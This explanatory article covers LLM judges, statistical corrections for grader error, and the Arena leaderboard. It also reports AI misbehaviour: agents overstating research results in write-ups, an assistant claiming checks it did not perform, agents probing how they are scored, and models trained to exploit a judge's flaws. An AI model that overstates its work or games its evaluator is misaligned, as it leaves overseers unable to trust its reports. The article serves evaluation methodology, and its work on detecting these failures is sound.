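The judges that share mistakes agree more often, so developers who chose a panel by agreement alone would pick the worse one. A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 15 replies for the panel that shares mistakes, compared with about once in 730 for the other panel.

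Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example, φ is 0.57 for the second panel, so its three judges are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

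All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. The panel was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for the average judge. The comparison with the average judge matters because evaluators don't know which judge is best until they have correct labels.

Kohli treated the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label, on a dataset where annotators are known to disagree. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible minority views. This problem is smaller for questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on such questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

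### Cues that sway a judge

Irrelevant details in the prompt can also change a verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish this kind of bias from ordinary error. A judge that misses a drug's danger through lack of knowledge makes an error, while one that detects the danger but passes the reply once someone adds a citation is biased. Evaluators can test for bias by changing one detail and judging the same output again.

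Seeing an earlier low score can lower the rating a model gives. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, some prompts described a text as a revision and gave it a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. This lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 5 and the share of texts it passed by 22 percentage points, but hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's ratings. In a separate test on a company's classification data, an incorrect earlier label overturned about 10% of correct judgments.

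Judges that can check the facts themselves can also be swayed by a claim about an expert's verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. Depending on the judge and the task, this overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

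In one case, the judge confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database and gave it 0.99 out of 1. With the false expert verdict in the prompt, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but gave 0.70 and failed the agent. In 67% and 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful changes but also discarded some helpful corrections.

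Labels for an answer's source or date have similar effects. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o to choose one answer from each of 100 pairs of answers to general questions. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown source" moved its choices by 18 percentage points. An answer's date can be a good reason to doubt it. But GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned either kind of label, so reading them would not have revealed the effect.

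The evidence on length is mixed. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but longer answers may have been more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested the effect of padding existing answers. It counted a judge as biased if padding changed at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than showing the judge the same prompt twice did. All five judges from 2026 penalised padding on the better answer enough to meet that threshold, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding.

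Position bias used to be one of the best-known problems, because judges often favoured an answer for coming first or second. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 in 100 verdicts, beyond chance, for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 in 100 for the judges from 2026. Cheaper models that return only a probability for each option still had the bias, with up to 24 in 100 verdicts changing. An evaluator using one of these models can ask in both orders and average the probabilities, which removes the bias but doubles the cost.

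### Models' reports on their own work

An AI agent that reports on its own work is also grading itself, even if nobody asks it for a score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Anyone grading only the write-ups would have given both models too much credit.

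Expert readers can also reject work that an agent presents as finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to show how often this happens, and people may judge work on their own question harshly. But those researchers knew what a sound answer required, and a general-purpose judge might not.

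If the health assistant writes "I checked your medicines for interactions and found none", the makers should look for the search in its log and repeat the search. An LLM judge that reads only that sentence has no evidence that the check took place. The judge should examine the log before it sees the assistant's summary, because a confident claim of success may sway the judge, just as a verdict attributed to an expert does.

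### Choosing a remedy

Hiding authorship takes almost no effort and prevents the shift that Chae and colleagues found with "your own" labels. Evaluators should also remove earlier scores, reviewers' verdicts and irrelevant dates. But hiding authorship is not enough, because all of Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured themselves even when they could not see the names.

The makers can choose a judge from a different family than any of the assistants under test. This avoids the most direct form of self-preference, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping data. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a judge from a different company does little to reduce shared mistakes. After they allowed for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points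 more often than two from different companies.

Using a panel of judge models dilutes each model's preference for its own outputs. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on verifiable instructions, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as its members. Larger panels add little, since five of Kohli's nine judges already provided about 90% of the panel's independent votes. If there are enough human labels to identify one clearly better judge, using that judge alone may work better.

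Verifiable criteria help most when a program checks them. Pombal and colleagues' judges favoured their own code even though each test had a definite result, and running the tests would have avoided the problem. For criteria that need judgment, yes-or-no questions are still safer than asking which of two replies is better, because self-preference was much stronger in direct comparisons.

Of these remedies, only human spot checks can reveal a mistake that all the judges share. Because these checks are expensive, makers may have pharmacists read only the replies on which the judges disagree. In the worked example with partly shared errors, the pharmacists would read 115 replies and find only 5 of the panel's 65 mistakes, because the other 60 are among the 885 unanimous verdicts. If they also label a random 100 of the unanimous replies, they should find about 7 mistakes, and the chance of finding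 none is about one in a thousand.

To measure self-preference, the makers can have pharmacists label replies from both assistants as safe or unsafe without knowing which assistant wrote them, then compare how often the judge passes each assistant's unsafe replies. They need many unsafe replies, because even with 100 from each assistant, a difference between 30 and 20 wrong passes could be due to chance.

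## Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an LLM judge labels 1,000 of the health assistant's replies and marks 40% of them unsafe. The usual 95% confidence interval is 37% to 43%. The judge costs little to run, so the makers have it label 100,000 replies, which narrows the interval to between 39.7% and 40.3%. But this interval only describes how often the judge chooses "unsafe". If the judge flags many safe replies, the true rate could be 29%, and having it grade more replies would make the makers more confident in the 40% figure without correcting the error.

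In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 graded answers, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

### Working back to the true rate

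To correct the score, the makers need to know how often the judge makes each kind of error. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe replies it labels safe. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80, measured against pharmacists' labels.

The judge's "unsafe" labels include the unsafe replies it catches and the safe replies it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of unsafe replies, then

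reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a reported rate of 40%, θ is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6%. In 1,000 replies, about 286 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag 257 of them. It would also flag 143 of the 714 safe replies, for a total of 400 flagged replies.

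Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. The correction matters most for assistants that rarely give unsafe replies, because the judge has more safe replies to flag by mistake. If 5% of an assistant's replies were unsafe, this judge would flag 23.5% of all its replies.

The makers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the pharmacists label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same month. They mark 56 unsafe, of which the judge flags 50, and 144 safe, of which the judge flags 28. The estimated sensitivity is 0.89 and the specificity is 0.81, so the corrected rate is 29.4%. Its variance is approximately

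[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of replies that only the judge has labelled, *q*₁ is sensitivity and *q*₀ is specificity. The pharmacists found *m*₁ unsafe and *m*₀ safe replies. Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more replies. With 1,000 judge-labelled replies, the 95% interval extends 8.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, and with 100,000 it still extends 7.4.

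The makers could get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and using only the pharmacists' 200 labels, which give a rate of 28%, plus or minus 6.2 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

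### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every assistant can give wrong corrected scores, because those rates can differ between assistants. Suppose a second assistant has the same true rate of 28.6%, but the judge's specificity on its replies is only 0.70, perhaps because of self-preference. The judge labels 0.286 × 0.90 + 0.714 × 0.30, or 47.1%, of the second assistant's replies unsafe. Correcting this with the first assistant's specificity of 0.80 gives (0.471 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 38.8%.

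The raw scores were seven points apart, but the correction makes these two equally safe assistants look ten points apart, which is a worse comparison. The right specificity would have given 28.6% for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

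The main problem was that Mistral's labels barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies errors in the other numbers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false lead, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind Qwen to 53 points ahead.

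Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can catch a bad comparison, but a comparison that passes can still be wrong. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues take the judge's average over all items and add the average of the human label minus the judge's label on a smaller sample that people have also labelled.

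With "unsafe" counted as 1 and "safe" as 0, the judge's average over the 100,000 replies is 0.40. On the 200 labelled replies, the pharmacists' average is 0.28 and the judge's is 0.39. The estimate is therefore 0.40 + (0.28 − 0.39) = 0.29.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²(difference) / *n* + σ²(judge) / *N*)

where *n* is the number of labelled replies and *N* is the number that only the judge has graded. When *N* is very large, the width depends almost entirely on the first term: how much the gap between human and judge varies from reply to reply, and how many replies people have labelled. In the example, the judge raised 28 false alarms and missed 6 unsafe replies, which gives an interval of 5.5 points either side. A consistent error does less damage. If a judge scoring replies from 1 to 5 were always exactly one point too harsh, the method would remove the error completely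 without widening the interval.

If the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies the makers want to measure, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. With large enough samples, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate. This guarantee fails if the pharmacists label only replies that users complained about. It can also fail if the makers use the 200 labels to improve the judge's prompt and then reuse them for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the predictions have to be independent of the data used to correct them.

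A poor judge can still make the interval wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all replies − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value for the health assistant is about 0.59.

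| Method | Unsafe replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 40.0% | ± 0.3 |
| Misclassification correction | 29.4% | ± 7.4 |
| Pharmacists' labels alone | 28.0% | ± 6.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 29.0% | ± 5.5 |
| PPI++ | 28.6% | ± 4.8 |

The order of the corrected methods has a theoretical explanation. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the misclassification correction in large samples. The misclassification correction uses the pharmacists' labels only to estimate error rates, and ignores what they show about how common unsafe replies are.

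The misclassification correction has an advantage over subtracting the average difference when the labelled sample is out of date. Suppose an update raises the true unsafe rate to 50% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and 0.80. The judge labels 55% of replies unsafe. Subtracting the old average difference of 11 points gives 44%, but the misclassification formula gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But an update can also change the style of the replies, which can change the judge's error rates, so labelling a fresh random sample for each version is safer than using the old sample with either method.

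Even fresh labels can't make a very poor judge useful. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

In the health example, PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as about 340 would be on their own. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this gain. If the judge's labels are right no more often than the outputs of the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many items the judge labels.

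The first step of the proof shows that a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The second step shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

For example, suppose 90% of an assistant's replies are safe and 90% of the judge's labels are right. In 1,000 replies, 100 are unsafe and the judge makes 100 mistakes. At best, it catches all 100 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 100 safe ones, so half of its warnings are false. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the assistant and the judge both improve to 99%, half of the warnings are still false, and ρ² rises only to 0.49. A judge that passed every reply would also be right 90% of the time in the first case, but it would save no human labels.

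Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on two benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. The savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped, but the savings stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

The limit is looser when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is a factor of four. But developers testing their newest model often have no judge that is clearly better than it, so they can reasonably hope to reduce the human labels they need from 400 to 200, but not to 20.

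### Reporting a corrected score

Fiedler's checklist asks evaluators to state whether a score is corrected and by which method, and whether systems share the labels used for the correction. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and explain which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. For the health assistant, a report could read:

> The judge labelled 40.0% of 100,000 replies unsafe. Pharmacists independently labelled another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same month and not used to develop the judge. On these 200, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.89 (50 of 56), a specificity of 0.81 (116 of 144) and a J of 0.70. The unsafe rate estimated by prediction-powered inference is 29.0% (95% interval 23.5% to 34.5%). The interval accounts for random variation in which replies were sampled, but not for differences between pharmacists or between repeated runs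 of the judge.

When two systems are compared, Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J with its own interval. If J is low or differs between systems, the evaluator should make a weaker claim. Trying several corrections and reporting only the most favorable result would defeat the purpose of correcting the score.

### Correcting towards whose answer?

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree, or that a protocol has settled their disagreements. When people disagree about the labels, the correction moves the score towards the one implied by whichever group or guideline determined them.

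Suppose the pharmacists' guideline counts a reply as unsafe if it buries an urgent warning. If the guideline accepted buried warnings, they would have marked 42 of the 200 replies unsafe instead of 56. Prediction-powered inference would then give an estimate of 0.40 + (0.21 − 0.39) = 0.22 instead of 0.29. Each estimate is valid under its own guideline, but neither interval includes the uncertainty about which guideline is better.

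The makers could instead estimate the share of annotators who would call a reply unsafe, averaged over all replies. The human label would then be a soft label, such as 0.4, instead of 0 or 1, but the prediction-powered formula stays the same. One annotator per reply is enough for an unbiased estimate if the makers choose that person at random from the population whose views they want to measure. If 40% of the population would call a reply unsafe, a random person's vote is 0.4 on average. More annotators per reply would narrow the interval.

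The new target can give a very different result. Suppose that out of 100 replies, everyone would call 20 unsafe, 40% of people would call another 30 unsafe, and nobody would call the other 50 unsafe.

| What the makers want to know | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of replies that most people would call unsafe | 20% |
| Average share of people who would call a reply unsafe | 32% |
| Share of replies that at least 30% of people would call unsafe | 50% |

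Guerdan and colleagues recommend targets like the one in the last row and treat the cutoff as a policy decision. This target needs many annotators per reply. With three annotators, a reply that 40% of people would call unsafe still has a 22% chance of getting no "unsafe" votes.

Sensitivity and specificity are also harder to interpret when the target is the average share. A judge that always matched the majority would flag 20 of these 100 replies. Measured against one random person's vote on each reply, it would catch an average of 20 out of 32 "unsafe" votes, for a sensitivity of about 0.63. The 12 it missed would be minority opinions, and the judge's sensitivity would change if the assistant produced more or fewer contested replies.

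## Leaderboards and optimisation against the score

Even a carefully corrected score can stop tracking safety once developers compete to raise it. Leaderboards, public rankings of models by score, encourage this competition. Ganhotra points out that AI companies use leaderboard scores to promote new models, and customers use them to decide what to buy.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known leaderboard for open-ended questions is Arena, formerly LMArena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026.

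A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is A's rating minus B's. A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Ties count as half a win for each model, and votes on rarely compared pairs get more weight.

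Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. Each result implies a 100-point gap, so A is 200 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

Small gaps in leaderboard scores mean very little. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) note that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena in early May 2026. They put the first model's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53%. The standard formula gives 57%, which is still close to even.

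Arena therefore shows a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. If three models have confidence intervals entirely above a given model's interval, and eight others have intervals that overlap it, that model could rank anywhere from 4th to 12th.

One rating per model also can't describe every pair correctly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Replies from related models differ in fewer ways, so a small advantage may decide more of the votes. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but the effect matters to developers comparing a new version with an old one. For them, the votes between those two versions are a better guide than the ratings.

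### When voters want different things

A rating averages the preferences of the people who voted, on the questions they asked. Suppose half of all voters like warm replies and choose assistant A over B 80% of the time, while the other half like short replies and choose B 80% of the time. The two assistants get the same rating, although nearly every voter has a clear favourite. If the people who like warm replies become 60% of voters, A wins 56% of the votes and moves 42 points ahead, even though neither assistant has changed.

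Moondra and colleagues found signs of such differences in about 89,000 votes on 52 models. They ranked the models separately for each language family. In these rankings, the top five models were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. Grok-4, one of the five, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic. Some of this may be chance, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, which is far too few to rank 52 models.

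Their other evidence is weaker. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is offset by a vote for the other model in the same pair. But that would also happen if all voters had the same tastes and every pair split 64 to 36. They also found that five rankings could "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set predicts it well, so two opposite rankings with large gaps between models would cover almost every vote, even if people voted at random.

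*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between the two correlations can't come from users' tastes. These users asked an average of 59 questions each, and the data covered 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. With so few votes, even people with identical tastes would have produced very different rankings.

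A high position on Arena is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will serve the health assistant's users. In November 2025, Arena added rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare. These rankings cover more relevant questions, but a voter who asks about warfarin may still not notice that an answer is dangerous.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers have at least four ways to raise a score without improving the property it is supposed to measure: publishing the best of many attempts, training on the test, matching the grader's preferred style, and exploiting the grader's flaws.

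Suppose the makers submit ten equally good variants of their assistant, each with a true rating of 1,200. Each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. There is an 82% chance that at least one variant will score above 1,210 by luck. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the makers publish only the best result, it will be about 15 points too high on average.

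| Equally good variants | Average excess in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and 1,000 decisive votes give a standard error of about 11 points if the opponents are evenly matched and their ratings are already known. An extra 15 points raises a model's predicted win rate only from 50% to 52%, but it could move the model up about 15 places when 50 models are within 50 points of one another.

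Testing many variants can also find a better one. If the variants' true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 22 points above average. About half of that lead is real and the rest is luck, which disappears when the winner is rated only on votes from new people. If Arena instead combines the old votes with an equal number of new ones, half of the luck remains.

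Selection inflates scores less when the variants succeed and fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence of a real advantage. In their examples, 27 related variants needed the same allowance for selection as 5 to 19 independent ones. This result applies to benchmarks where every variant answers the same questions. On Arena, variants receive different prompts and voters, so their errors are probably closer to independent.

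### The Leaderboard Illusion and the reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this kind of selection was distorting Arena. They combined public and private records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena let providers withdraw variants without publishing their scores.

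Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper is less clear about how much providers gained. Its summary says testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but its main text says 20 variants add about 50. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

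LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the 100-point figure because the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It attributed the difference between the identical copies to statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped.

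LMArena is right that the identical copies don't show a fault in the ratings, because a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when the intervals are roughly 20 points either way. But choosing the best of many attempts exploits this noise. LMArena's figure of 11 points is also plausible. For 50 equally good variants, the calculation above gives about 14 points if each receives 3,000 decisive votes, and about 25 with the minimum of 1,000 votes. The effect is therefore probably much smaller than 100 points, but still large enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

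Giving every provider the same chance to test in private would be fairer to providers, but it wouldn't correct the published scores. It would also favour providers that can afford to build many variants.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several improvements. In September 2025, Arena started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also started marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they received enough fresh votes after release. It had originally promised a similar label only for providers that tested more than 10 models in parallel.

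In May 2026, Arena found two biases in votes from conversations that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation to keep them from affecting the ratings.

Arena's April 2026 policy requires providers that show a model there before its official release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Providers can still test multiple variants, and Arena shares the results with them privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended first that every attempt be published, but the policy doesn't require providers to do this.

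Arena also has a new conflict of interest. Constantin reports that Arena's sales of detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses reached $100 million a year by June 2026. This makes independent checks more important, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

### Training on the test

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a model can solve 70% of them without having seen the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 100 typical items, it will score about 76%.

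Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two well-known coding benchmarks. Models did much better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. This is good evidence that exposure matters, but items that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier. In their 2026 launch material for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI and Anthropic also noted signs of memorisation in coding benchmarks but still reported the scores.

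Arena is less vulnerable because visitors keep writing new prompts. But people often ask about similar things, and Arena shares conversations with the providers of unreleased models it tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while the providers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. A company could use these conversations to make its model more helpful to everyone, or only to win more votes on Arena.

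### Matching the grader's taste

Developers can also adapt a model's style to whoever grades it. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that differed from the publicly available one. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said it would also add the public version, and changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

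According to The Decoder, LMArena has defended optimising for preferences, calling the use of tests and data to suit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is reasonable if LMArena presents the leaderboard only as a measure of what voters like. If the makers of the health assistant train it to sound warmer and voters enjoy its replies more, its rating has risen for a good reason, but the higher rating doesn't show that its advice is safer.

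Arena can partly correct for style by including the length and formatting of each reply in its calculation, which lets it estimate how a model would do if its replies looked more like its opponents'. This corrects only for features that Arena measures, so a model could still gain from flattery or unjustified confidence. The correction can also remove a real advantage, since a numbered list may get more votes because it makes the instructions for taking a medicine easier to follow.

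### Exploiting the grader's flaws

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. LLM judges gave it a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after an adjustment for length, and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The results show that someone could get a top score without answering any questions, though they don't show that developers were cheating.

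Newer evaluations tend to give the grader something more specific to check. HealthBench has a separate rubric for each conversation, and coding benchmarks run the software. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, ranks AI agents partly by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users show disapproval or have to retry.

These measures can also be flawed. Agent Arena's original score for "steerability" counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user pointed it out. A model therefore earned no credit for avoiding mistakes, and making more of them gave it more chances to pass. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every reply it could judge.

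AI agents may look for information about scoring without help from their developers. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had tried to find out how they were scored.

### Training against a judge

Many developers now use a judge's scores or a rubric as the reward in training. The model produces several replies, the judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. At first, this may correct mistakes that people would also object to. Later, the model may mostly learn what this judge misses or overrates.

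Suppose the makers train the health assistant against a judge. After each round, pharmacists label 200 of its replies to new questions, without seeing the judge's scores:

| Training round | Judge: share safe | Pharmacists: share safe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72% | 71% |
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% |

The first round appears to have helped. After that, the judge's score keeps rising while the pharmacists' does not. Perhaps the assistant has learned to end every reply with a paragraph of warnings, which the judge rewards even when the advice above it is wrong. With 200 replies per round, the fall from 78% to 73% could be chance, but the 21-point gap between the judge and the pharmacists is too large to be chance. The makers should keep the version from the first or second round and fix the judge before training further.

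Singh and colleagues trained models on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the gain is weak evidence about votes on the real Arena. The objection is fair because, without human votes on the same replies, the experiment can't show whether the models became better at answering such prompts or just better at producing replies the judge rates highly.

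LLM judges rank models differently from people even before anyone trains models to score well with the judges. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used an LLM judge to compare each model's replies with those of one fixed "anchor" model. For a dozen choices of anchor, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the judge's ranking and Arena's human ranking was between 0.43 and 0.54, which means the judge ordered about 71% to 77% of pairs of models the same way as voters did. A developer who chose between two models using only the judge's ranking would often pick the one that voters liked less.

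A metric may also be least reliable for the systems that developers have optimised against it, as COMET-22's results in translation suggested.

### Too many decimal places

Leaderboards often rank models by differences too small to measure. If a model gets 80% on a benchmark of 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 3.5 points either way, even if every label is correct. Reporting the score as 80.2% makes it look more precise than it is.

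Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. In 391 cases, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to count as evidence that it was better, even before allowing for hidden attempts. Rankings based on human votes can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing very few votes can change which models rank at the top.

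More items would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't help if the benchmark measured the wrong thing. For example, a set of medical exam questions may test factual knowledge well but be a poor test of whether an assistant notices that a user has left out an important symptom. Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, examining how well each benchmark's tasks represented the ability it was supposed to measure. It warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to poorly supported claims, misdirected research and misguided policy, and it offers a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

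### What leaderboards do well

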